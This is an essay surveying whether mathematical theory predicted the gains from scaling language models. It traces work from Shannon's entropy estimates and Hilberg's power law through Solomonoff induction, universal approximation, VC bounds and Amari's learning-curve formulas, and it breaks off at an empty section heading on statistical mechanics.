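# Whether mathematical theory predicted or explained the gains from scaling language models

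## What a theory would have had to predict

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. Such models have become far more capable since the late 2010s, mainly because developers trained bigger networks on more text with more computation, which researchers call scaling. How far mathematical theory predicted that scaling would work is disputed. The relevant theory goes back at least to 1948, when the engineer Claude Shannon founded information theory. Some of it looks in hindsight like a forecast, but other parts gave reasons to expect failure. Judging whether theory predicted the gains requires stating exactly what there was to predict, which means first defining a few terms.

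### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps fifty thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every entry a probability of coming next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training as a loop. Developers start with random numbers in the network and feed it a stretch of real text. At each position, the network assigns some probability to the token that actually follows. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which way to adjust each number to make the real text slightly more probable, and the process repeats on new text. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it involves no grammar lessons or labelled answers.

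The measure of success is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each word, taken over a long text it did not train on. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model given the first three words puts a probability of 1/8 on "chocolate". The loss on that word is 3 bits with base-2 logarithms or, equivalently, about 2.1 nats with natural logarithms. If the probability had been 1/2, the loss would have been only 1 bit.

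The same number gives the length of the shortest file into which the model's predictions could compress the text. Greene used this to compare three models of the Qwen3 family on news articles from 2026, published after the models came out. The smallest, with 600 million adjustable numbers, needed 0.80 bits per byte of text, a model of 4 billion needed 0.66, and one of 14 billion needed 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. (These figures leave out the models themselves, which take up far more space than the articles.)

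No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, a writer may continue with "chocolate", "music" or almost anything else. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. For a predictor that sees the previous n tokens, the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the language's statistics. It shrinks as n grows and approaches a limit, the entropy rate. Training can remove only the loss above this limit, called the excess loss. Nobody knows the entropy rate of ordinary text exactly, so any figure for the excess loss depends on an estimate.

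Three quantities describe scale. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of training tokens, which measures the amount of text. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it follows from N and D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues counted these operations in an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes twice as many operations as prediction. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. For the largest model in the study, with about 1.5 billion parameters, one pass through the study's 23 billion tokens would have taken about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

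### What an exponent means

In a power law, the loss L is proportional to a negative power of some quantity x: L = (k/x)^α, where k is a constant and α is the exponent. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose steepness is α. Every doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2^(−α), so halving the loss requires multiplying x by 2^(1/α).

The exponent appears inside another exponent there, so small differences in it change the result greatly. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.095 for the amount of training data. The table includes two larger values for comparison.

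| Exponent | Data needed to halve the loss | Loss left after doubling the data | Loss left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | about 1,500 times as much | 94% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 71% | 32% |
| 1 | twice as much | 50% | 10% |

If the data exponent were 1, halving the loss would take twice as much data. At 0.095, each halving takes about 1,500 times as much. Even a difference of 0.008 in the exponent matters, because another fit in the same study put it at 0.103, which reduces the multiple to about 840.

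Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the formula cannot hold forever, because it falls towards zero and the entropy rate is above zero. The formula gives a loss of about 2.8 nats per token at a billion training tokens, and half that, 1.4 nats, at about 1.5 trillion. But their fitted laws begin to contradict one another at about 1.7 nats, and they expected the laws to break down at or before that point. Formulas that add a constant for the entropy rate don't fall towards zero. Their exponents describe only the loss above that constant, so they aren't directly comparable with exponents from formulas without one.

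### Five separate claims

People who say that theory "predicted scaling" may mean any of five things:

1. Loss falls as models and their training data grow.
2. It falls as a power law.
3. The exponent has a certain value.
4. A certain division of a compute budget between parameters and data gives the lowest loss.
5. Lower loss brings useful abilities.

The least demanding of these predictions is that loss falls with scale. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to an old family of theorems, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which limit how badly a learner can do on new examples after seeing a given number of old ones. The bounds are loose, but they help explain why networks tend to do better with more data. They only set a maximum error, so a company deciding whether to pay for ten times the data learns from them that the result should not be terrible,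 but very little about how good it will be.

A power law is a much more definite prediction, because loss could instead have fallen exponentially, which is faster in the long run, or with the logarithm of the data, or it could have stopped falling at some size. These curves look alike over a narrow range, so telling them apart takes measurements across many orders of magnitude. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues reported spanned more than seven. Even when a power law is well established, its exponent is needed to work out how much more scale a given improvement requires.

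A theory needs two exponents to predict how best to divide a compute budget C between network size N and the amount of training text D. Suppose the excess loss is the sum of a part due to the network being too small, which falls as N^(−a), and a part due to the text being too short, which falls as D^(−b). With C = 6ND fixed, a larger network must be trained on less text, and the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). If the two exponents are equal, a budget a hundred times larger should go to a network ten times larger, trained on ten times the text. If b is twice a, the network should grow about 22 times and the text less than five. An error in either exponent therefore leads to a poor division of the budget. The two best-known fits, of 2020 and 2022, recommended different divisions.

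The results so far concern loss, but hardly anyone uses a language model for its loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks that people care about. They compared the question to economic growth, where a smooth total does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. Lower loss has turned out to be connected to better performance, but only loosely. In November 2026 OpenAI released the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress in AI. Raschka finds it striking that the figures still track perceived performance so well, since they measure prediction and not success at tasks. But the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.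 Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which quotes the reply, also notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The progress of those years came almost entirely from reasoning methods and other training after pretraining, so even a correct theory of loss would not have predicted it.

### Prediction, explanation and extrapolation

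In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. This was a prediction because Le Verrier derived the result before anyone had observed it, and finding no planet there would have counted against the theory.

Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit. It is a power law with an exponent of 3/2, and Kepler got it from astronomical measurements. Newton derived it from gravitation almost seventy years later, so his derivation explained the law but did not predict it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists Kepler's laws with those of Boyle, Ohm and others as regularities that people measured first and understood afterwards.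 Explaining a known regularity is no lesser an achievement than predicting a new one, but the theory should not be credited with the discovery.

Extrapolating a trend requires no theory. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chip maker Intel, saw that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and projected that this would continue for another ten years. His projection held up well. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, and the original trend gave no basis for predicting that change.

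To show that theory predicted one of the five claims about language models, we would need a text, dated before anyone had measured the models' learning curves, that derives the claim from something other than those curves. The prediction should also be specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "more data helps", which is hard to refute.

An explanation must do more than derive a power law from some assumption about text, because many unrelated mechanisms produce power laws. Simon and colleagues therefore think the decisive test is whether a theory can calculate the exponent in advance from properties of the data and the network. Cagnetta and colleagues do this for training data by measuring two other exponents in the text. The first, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The second, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about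 the next token shrinks as the context lengthens. Their theory gives γ/(2β) as the exponent for training data, with no constant adjusted to fit the learning curve. Power laws in language models were well known by 2026, so the work explains their existence rather than predicting it. It could still predict the exponent for a collection of text on which nobody has yet trained a model.

To test an extrapolation, researchers fit a curve to small training runs, use it to predict the result of a large one, and then carry out the large run. A correct prediction shows that the curve is regular, but not why. Some calculations that look like theory are also extrapolations. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their other fits that loss should fall with compute with an exponent of 0.054, close to the 0.050 they measured, but every number in the calculation came from an experiment. They wrote that they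 had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without regard to the details of the molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics".

Extending a past trend can give badly wrong predictions, as OpenAI's figures of November 2026 show. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is stronger evidence against extrapolating over calendar time than against scaling laws, because the figures do not include the compute used to train each model. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the change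 in slope may be an artifact of the measurement.

### Foresight, hindsight or engineering

On one view, theory predicted the essentials. Information theory made predicting a text and compressing it the same problem, and Pachocki describes today's AI as mostly a matter of harnessing what comes out of training a very good compressor. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* traces many core components of deep learning to classical work on statistics, approximation and optimisation. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) links the scaling laws to much older regularities of language. It starts from Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. It then moves to the growth of vocabulary with the length of a text, to a conjecture that longer contexts make text more predictable along a power law, and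 finally to the fall in loss. Most of these steps are old, but the full argument dates from 2025 and leaves the numerical values of the exponents to later work.

Others hold that theory came afterwards and is now catching up. Simon and colleagues argue that a science of deep learning is emerging, much as thermodynamics followed the steam engine, but they write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues likewise say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text.

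A third group attributes the gains to engineering guided by fitted curves. Cheng (2026) states this view most bluntly in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claiming that no theory between 1948 and 2020 predicted that next-token prediction, pushed to its extreme, would yield reasoning and conversation. This is a philosophical essay, not a literature survey, so the claim needs checking against the older work. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that making a model bigger works only with very careful engineering, which is why the field did not discover scaling at once. If that is right, a correct theory could have looked refuted for years because the experiments were badly built.

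These views conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they mostly concern different claims. Cheng writes about abilities, the PAC bounds concern only whether error falls, and the argument over hindsight is about the power law and its exponent, so someone could accept all three positions. It is harder to settle whether a theorem counts as a prediction if it was correct and published early but played no part in anyone's decision to build a larger model.

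## Early results on prediction and language, 1948 to 1990

The earliest results that might count as predicting the gains from scaling come from communications engineering. An engineer who knows which messages are likely can give them shorter codes, so Shannon needed a mathematical description of English for *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wrote that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem, and he treated text as the output of a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it.

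### English from letter statistics

Shannon used 26 letters and a space to build a series of artificial languages that came closer and closer to English. When all 27 symbols were equally likely, the output began "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depended on the two before it, he got "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID". He then switched to whole words, with each word depending on the one before it, and produced "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

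Shannon made some of these samples with an ordinary book. For the version in which each letter depends on the one before it, he opened the book at random and copied a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he met the same letter, copied the one after it, and repeated the process with the new letter. This method picks each letter with roughly the right probability and needs no table of frequencies. Shannon noticed that the samples looked reasonable over about twice the range he had used to build them. He stopped at pairs of words because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of labour. Tabulating letter frequencies also takes far more work as the strings get longer, since there are about 20,000 possible strings of three symbols and about 200 trillion of ten.

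The paper also contains theorems about conditional entropy. For a letter whose N − 1 predecessors are known, Shannon wrote it as

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b),

where b runs over all blocks of N − 1 letters and j over all possible next letters. He proved that F_N converges to the entropy rate without ever rising. He also proved that no code can use fewer bits per letter on average than the entropy rate, and that codes exist which come as close to it as one likes.

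These theorems set a definite target for predicting any source with stable statistics. But F_N applies to a predictor that already knows every probability. It falls as the context gets longer, whereas scaling a language model means increasing its training text and the size of its network. A learner has to estimate the probabilities from examples, and the theorems do not specify how many it needs. They therefore do not establish even the first of the five claims, that loss falls as models and their training data grow.

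### The guessing game

Published tables of English letter frequencies covered strings of at most three letters, for which Shannon calculated an uncertainty of 3.1 bits per letter. To study longer contexts, he used people as the predictors. He pointed out in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, which helps them correct misprints or finish a sentence.

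In the simplest version of the game, the player guessed a passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each mistake. One player guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a second version, the player kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each one took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times.

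An identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the whole text from these numbers. The numbers are therefore a compressed version of the text and can be used to measure its information. If q_i is the share of letters that the player gets on the i-th guess, the uncertainty per letter is at most −Σ q_i log₂ q_i. Shannon also proved that for an ideal player it is at least Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i. The uncertainty equals this lower limit only when all the possible letters in each context are equally likely.

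For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters each from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Players guessing the letters could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. He ran a similar test with about 100 letters of context.

| Preceding letters known | Right on the first guess | Upper bound (bits per letter) | Lower bound (bits per letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 4.03 | 3.19 |
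| 1 | 29% | 3.42 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 60% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| about 100 | 80% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Shannon calculated the first two rows from frequency tables. The results for 14 letters are worse than those for 7, although extra context in English can never increase an ideal predictor's uncertainty. Shannon acknowledged that this was sampling error, as there were only a hundred samples per row. He warned that his lower bound assumes ideal guessing, though rough calculations suggested that the bound was safe. He concluded that long-range structure reduces the entropy of ordinary literary English to about one bit per letter.

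Recent measurements with language models are close to that estimate. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss was within Shannon's bounds. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a large language model, or about one bit per character at three or four characters per token. The largest Qwen3 model in Greene's comparison reached 0.60 bits per byte, which equals Shannon's lower bound for 100 letters, though on quite different text.

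In 1951 Shannon knew roughly what loss a good predictor of English could reach. He estimated it from human readers' guesses, and his experiment did not show whether a machine could do as well or how large it would have to be. The experiment did show that a good guesser draws on vocabulary, idiom and grammar, which is close to the later argument that prediction leads to intelligence.

### Hilberg's power law

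Shannon took his results to mean that the uncertainty levels off at around 100 letters. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg disagreed. He redrew Shannon's graph on logarithmic axes and saw, in the words of Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, a dozen points on "a straightish line". (Łukasz Dębowski, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, has studied the idea for more than twenty years.) If H(n) is the total uncertainty of a block of n letters, Hilberg's proposal was

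H(n) ∝ n^β, with β ≈ 0.5.

The uncertainty per letter then falls as n^(−0.5), so a context four times as long halves it. The entropy rate would be zero, meaning that a reader with unlimited context could predict the next letter with certainty. Dębowski calls this unrealistic, but adds that "we may be wrong".

The evidence was thin, since it covered at most 100 letters. Shannon's bounds do not fit a square-root law well over that range. The uncertainty falls from 4.03 bits with no context to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits with about 100 letters, a factor of between three and seven, whereas an exact square-root law would require a factor of ten. Assuming an entropy rate of zero, an exponent β of about 0.6 to 0.75 fits the bounds better.

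Dębowski's *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* describes a 1970s alternative to a power law, in which the uncertainty approaches its floor exponentially. When the formula was fitted to French text, the uncertainty fell most of the way to its floor within about a dozen letters. If this formula were right, contexts longer than a few words would hardly improve prediction.

Later researchers kept the power law but allowed for a floor:

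H(n) ≈ hn + An^β,

where h is the entropy rate and A is a constant. The uncertainty about the next letter is then h plus an excess that shrinks in proportion to n^(β−1). Ebeling and Pöschel, in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, tested this by counting strings of letters in *Moby Dick* and Grimms' tales, and they too found a square-root law. Counting soon becomes impossible, though. As Dębowski explains, it takes a sample of about 2^H(n) letters, and Ebeling's group could estimate H(n) safely only up to about 30. Their fitted values were h ≈ 0.4 bits and A ≈ 3.1 bits. If the same formula holds for blocks of 100 letters, H(100) is about 71 bits, and counting would take more than 10²¹ letters. A predictor that uses long contexts therefore has to generalise from contexts that resemble the present one, because it will almost never have seen the same one before.

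Compression programs allow tests on far more text. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016) reports an experiment on 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of 7.8 gigabytes. It used PPM ("prediction by partial matching"), a compressor that predicts each character from earlier occurrences of the same context. The estimated entropy rate was positive in every language, contrary to Hilberg, but the exponent was nearly the same in all six. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* gives it as about 0.8. With that exponent, the excess falls as n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as much text, compared with four times for an exponent of 0.5.

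The two exponents measure slightly different things. A power law plus a constant fitted the compression data poorly, so the 2016 study put the power law inside an exponential. More importantly, Shannon's players already knew English, while a compressor learns only from the text it is compressing. For PPM, n is both the length of the context and the amount of training data. Its results are therefore learning curves for text, which makes them closer to neural scaling laws than Shannon's results are, but they depend on PPM as well as on language.

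Researchers still do not know whether the entropy rate of language is zero. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Hilberg's original conjecture is now considered too strong. Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, regards a positive rate as the mainstream view but not a certainty. When Scheibner and colleagues extended the guessing game to about 10,000 characters of web text, the loss was still falling, though much more slowly than the data for short contexts would suggest. In poetry, the loss seemed to level off.

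Of the work through 1990, Hilberg's comes closest to the second claim, that loss falls as a power law. He proposed a power law for the predictability of language thirty years before OpenAI measured one in neural networks. But he extrapolated it from a graph without deriving it, and it relates predictability to the amount of context. Connecting it to the amount of training data requires a further argument, which several researchers have made since 2020. An experiment by Scheibner and colleagues gives some support for a link. In a model they trained, predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while predictions from long contexts kept improving slowly.

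The hypothesis also implies, as Dębowski points out, that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can generate natural text. A machine with k states can carry at most log₂ k bits of information from the first half of a text to the second. If the power-law term is real, the amount of information shared by the two halves of a natural text grows without limit as the text gets longer. A larger model would therefore always have something left to learn, but the hypothesis does not determine how much each extra parameter would help.

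### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Shannon's theory starts from known probabilities. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict a sequence when nobody knows what process produces it. He published a method in 1964 and proved its main theorem in 1978.

Solomonoff defined his predictor using a general-purpose computer whose program comes from coin flips, one bit at a time. The chance of getting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so a short program is far more likely than a long one. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the sequence x. After x, the predictor gives the next symbol b the probability M(xb)/M(x). In effect, it averages the predictions of every program that could have produced x, giving shorter programs more weight, which is a mathematical version of Occam's razor.

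The theorem assumes only that the data come from some probability distribution μ that a computer program could calculate. Suppose the shortest such program has K bits. Coin flips produce it with probability 2^(−K), so up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x) for every x.

Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss, over a sequence of any length, exceeds that of someone who knows μ by at most about K bits. Solomonoff stated the result for sequences of bits and squared errors. In his version, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, come to at most (K ln 2)/2. Because this sum is finite even for an infinite sequence, the predictions must converge to the true probabilities.

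This is a strong result from weak assumptions, and it also gives a rate. If the total excess loss is at most K bits, the average over the first n symbols is at most K/n, an exponent of 1. The exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured were below 0.1. The two are compatible, partly because K may be enormous. If the shortest program for the statistics of English, including all the facts that help to predict it, were a trillion bits long, the bound on the average excess after a trillion characters would still be one bit per character, roughly the entire entropy of English by Shannon's estimate. Because K is unknown, we can't tell how much text it takes for the bound to become useful.

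The method is also impossible to run, because calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this in general. Running more programs for longer brings an estimate closer to M(x) from below, but there is no way to know how close it is. No computable predictor can offer the same guarantee. For any such predictor, a short program can calculate its prediction at each step and output the bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor will do badly on the resulting sequence forever, even though the sequence is perfectly regular.

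Weaker guarantees hold for practical programs. From the late 1970s, researchers developed "universal" compressors, whose output approaches the entropy rate for any source with stable statistics, though the speed can vary greatly between methods. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* compares known results for two such methods on the simplest possible source, a series of fair coin flips. The excess over the entropy rate falls as 1/log n for the Lempel–Ziv method, the basis of the zip format, and as (log n)/n for PPM. To halve the excess it has after a million symbols, PPM needs a little over two million symbols in total, whereas Lempel–Ziv needs a trillion. A proof that a learner will eventually reach the best possible loss therefore does not show how quickly its loss will fall.

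Solomonoff's theorem supports a version of the first claim for an ideal learner, whose predictions become as good as any can be with enough data. There was no reason to expect a neural network to behave like that learner, because the network does not search through all programs.

### Networks that can represent any function

Whether a neural network could represent a good predictor at all was a separate question, which mathematicians answered in 1989. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White independently proved versions of what became known as the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko's version concerns a network with a single layer of units between input and output:

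g(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j), summed over j = 1, …, m.

Here x is a list of input numbers, m is the number of units, and a_j, w_j and b_j are the adjustable parameters. The function σ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1. For any continuous function f on a bounded region such as a cube, and any tolerance ε > 0, some m and some choice of parameters make g(x) differ from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region.

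The one-input case shows why. The difference between two steep steps set slightly apart is a narrow bump, and enough bumps of different heights can approximate any continuous curve. In a language model, the input would be a numerical code for the context, and the outputs would be the probabilities of the next token. A wide enough network could bring its outputs as close as we like to the true probabilities. Widening a network also never raises the lowest loss it can reach, because the extra units can have weights of zero.

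This is the first claim for network size, but only for a network with the best possible parameters. The theorem gives no reason to prefer neural networks to polynomials, since Karl Weierstrass had proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval. It also takes the function f as given everywhere, while a developer has only examples. Many networks can fit those examples equally well but differ on other inputs. The theorem also does not show that training will find the right parameters. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White acknowledged this when they listed inadequate learning and too few units among the possible causes of failure in practice.

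Solomonoff's theorem allows unlimited computation and the 1989 theorems leave out data, so neither could help anyone divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. The 1989 theorems also don't give the number of units needed for a given accuracy, which Cybenko considered the important open question. He strongly suspected that the number would be astronomical for the overwhelming majority of problems.

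## Learning-curve theory, 1967 to 1996

Cybenko's open question was about the size of the network. Other mathematicians asked how many examples a learner needs. They studied the learning curve, which plots a learner's error on new cases against the number of training examples, t. They tried to derive the curve's shape without running experiments.

The shape of the learning curve turned out to depend heavily on the problem. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart analysed the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, the rule fails only when all t training examples come from the wrong class. The probability of that is 2^(−t), so ten examples bring the error below one in a thousand. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2023) also describes a problem in which the classes overlap. There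 the rule's error falls towards 1/3, and the part above 1/3 shrinks as roughly 1.5/t². The rule's learning curve is exponential on the first problem and a power law on the second, so a theorem covering all problems could only set a limit on the error.

### Bounds for the worst case

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, published such a limit between 1968 and 1971. It bounds how much worse a classifier will do on new cases when a developer has picked it from many candidates for making the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Testing a single classifier chosen in advance is like running an opinion poll, because the error rate in a random sample of t examples differs from the true rate by an amount that shrinks as 1/√t. But training picks the best of many candidates, and with enough of them, one will do well on the training examples by luck.

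Suppose there are F candidates. The chance that a particular one's training error is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2tε²), so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most F times as large. If we accept a risk δ of being wrong, the gap between training and test error is at most

√(ln(2F/δ) / 2t).

The limit on error is much tighter in the noiseless case, where one candidate is exactly right and training can discard every candidate that makes a mistake. A candidate with a true error of ε makes no mistakes on t examples with probability (1 − ε)^t, or about e^(−εt). With the same risk δ that the limit fails, every remaining candidate out of the original F therefore has an error of at most ln(F/δ)/t. When labels are noisy, even the best candidate makes mistakes, so training has to compare error rates, and telling an error rate of 10% from 11% takes many examples.

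With a million candidates and a 1% risk that the bound fails, 1,000 noiseless examples limit the error to 1.8%, while the general formula limits the gap between training error and true error only to about 10 percentage points. Using 100 times as many examples divides the first limit by 100 and the second by 10.

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, which would make F infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways in which the candidates can label a given set of points. The VC dimension, V, is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in a plane, because a line can split three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. Once t exceeds V, the number of labellings is at most about (et/V)^V, which grows far more slowly than 2^t. The logarithm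 of this bound replaces ln F, and the limits become √(V/t) in general and V/t in the noiseless case, leaving out logarithmic factors.

These are the best limits that hold for all data. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that every class of candidates has some distribution of inputs that makes learning about as slow as the bound allows. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) add that if V is infinite, no useful guarantee can cover every distribution.

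A learning curve concerns one fixed problem, but the worst distribution behind the bound √(V/t) may be different for each t, so the bound does not predict a power law with an exponent of 1/2. Viering and Loog point out that a learning curve can fall much faster than the bound, even exponentially. They also report a recent theorem that, on noiseless problems, the best possible learner's curve can have only three shapes: exponential, power law or arbitrarily slow. The VC bound therefore supports a weak form of the first claim, that error falls with more data, but not the second, that it follows a power law. When t is smaller than V, the bound gives no information.

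### Amari's universal law

Shun-ichi Amari, of the University of Tokyo, calculated the average learning curve instead of the worst one. He measured error by the same loss that developers of language models use. In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), he proved that the loss of a noiseless classifier with m adjustable parameters approaches m/t when the number of training examples, t, is large, whatever the classifier's design.

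Language models are closer to what Amari called stochastic machines, which output probabilities because the right answer is partly random. For these, Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved that

test loss ≈ H₀ + m/2t, and training loss ≈ H₀ − m/2t.

H₀ corresponds to the entropy rate of text, and m/2t is the excess loss.

A biased coin shows where the formula comes from. Its one unknown parameter is p, the probability of heads. After t flips, the observed share of heads differs from p by a squared error of p(1 − p)/t on average. Predicting with a slightly wrong probability adds a loss of about the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the average excess loss is 1/(2t) for every coin. The same cancellation occurs for each of a network's m parameters, because the data give more precise estimates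 in the directions in parameter space where errors add more loss. The total is therefore m/(2t).

The proof assumes independent examples, a network that can represent the true probabilities exactly, and a single best setting of the parameters. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari dropped the second assumption in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*. The loss then approaches the best value the network can reach, and the excess over that value still falls as 1/t, with an "effective" complexity in place of m.

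In 1999 Sumio Watanabe showed that multilayer networks generally violate the assumption of a single best setting of the weights, because many settings can produce the same function. His paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* analyzes a network with four weights learning a function that is zero everywhere. Amari's formula gives an excess of 2/t, but the true figure is 2/(3t) when the learner averages over all plausible settings. Watanabe's correction can make the excess much smaller, but it leaves the exponent at 1.

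Other exponents appear if we count wrong decisions instead of measuring probabilities. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, used an approximation from physics to sort the possibilities:

| Machine and data | Error for large t | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no noise, one correct setting | a/t | 2 times as much |
| Deterministic, no noise, a whole region of correct settings | a/t² | 1.4 times as much |
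| Deterministic, noisy labels | a/√t | 4 times as much |
| Stochastic, noisy labels | c + a/t | 2 times as much |

This work comes close to what a theory would have had to predict, since it derives both a power law and its exponent. But the exponents it derives are all between 1/2 and 2, while Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.095 for training data.

### A test of the formula

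In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (1995), Müller, Finke and colleagues tested the formula m/2t on a parallel supercomputer. They gave a "teacher" network random weights and used it to label random inputs. They trained a "student" network of the same shape on up to 32,768 of these examples and measured its loss on 100,000 new ones. If the formula is right, a plot of the loss against 1/t should become a straight line with slope m/2 as t grows.

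| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | Parameters | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 4 | 88 | 44 | 47 |
| 8, 8, 4 | 108 | 54 | 57 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 172 | 86 | 98 |
| 16, 10, 4 | 212 | 106 | 104 |

The agreement is good for a formula with no adjustable constants, but the conditions were favourable because most of the students started training from the teacher's weights. When the 108-parameter student started from random weights, it ended with a somewhat higher loss but almost the same slope.

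That network needed about 3,000 examples before the formula applied. With fewer than about 400, the slope was only 24, because the student's hidden units had not yet taken on separate roles. Between about 400 and 3,000 examples, the loss fell faster than 1/t. The largest networks never reached the predicted line, even with all 32,768 examples. Amari, Murata and colleagues put the threshold at about 30 examples per parameter in a related paper, *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*.

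For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives an excess loss of 175/600, or about 0.29 nats per token. The figure is plausible, but the theory gives no reason to trust it. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while 30 per parameter would have required more than 5 trillion tokens, and successive tokens of a text are not independent examples.

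The formula fails more clearly when the amount of data changes. It implies that doubling the data halves the excess loss, whereas in the fit by Kaplan and colleagues each doubling lowers the loss by about 6 percent. Because that 6 percent applies to the whole loss and not just the excess, a thousandfold change in data is a better test than a single doubling. With a thousandth of GPT-3's data, the formula would give an excess of 290 nats, although assigning equal probability to fifty thousand tokens gives a loss of only about 11. On the fitted curve, the loss would not quite double.

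Müller and colleagues stressed that in nearly all practical situations loss would fall faster than 1/t. This was wrong for language models, whose loss falls far more slowly.

### Learning as statistical mechanics

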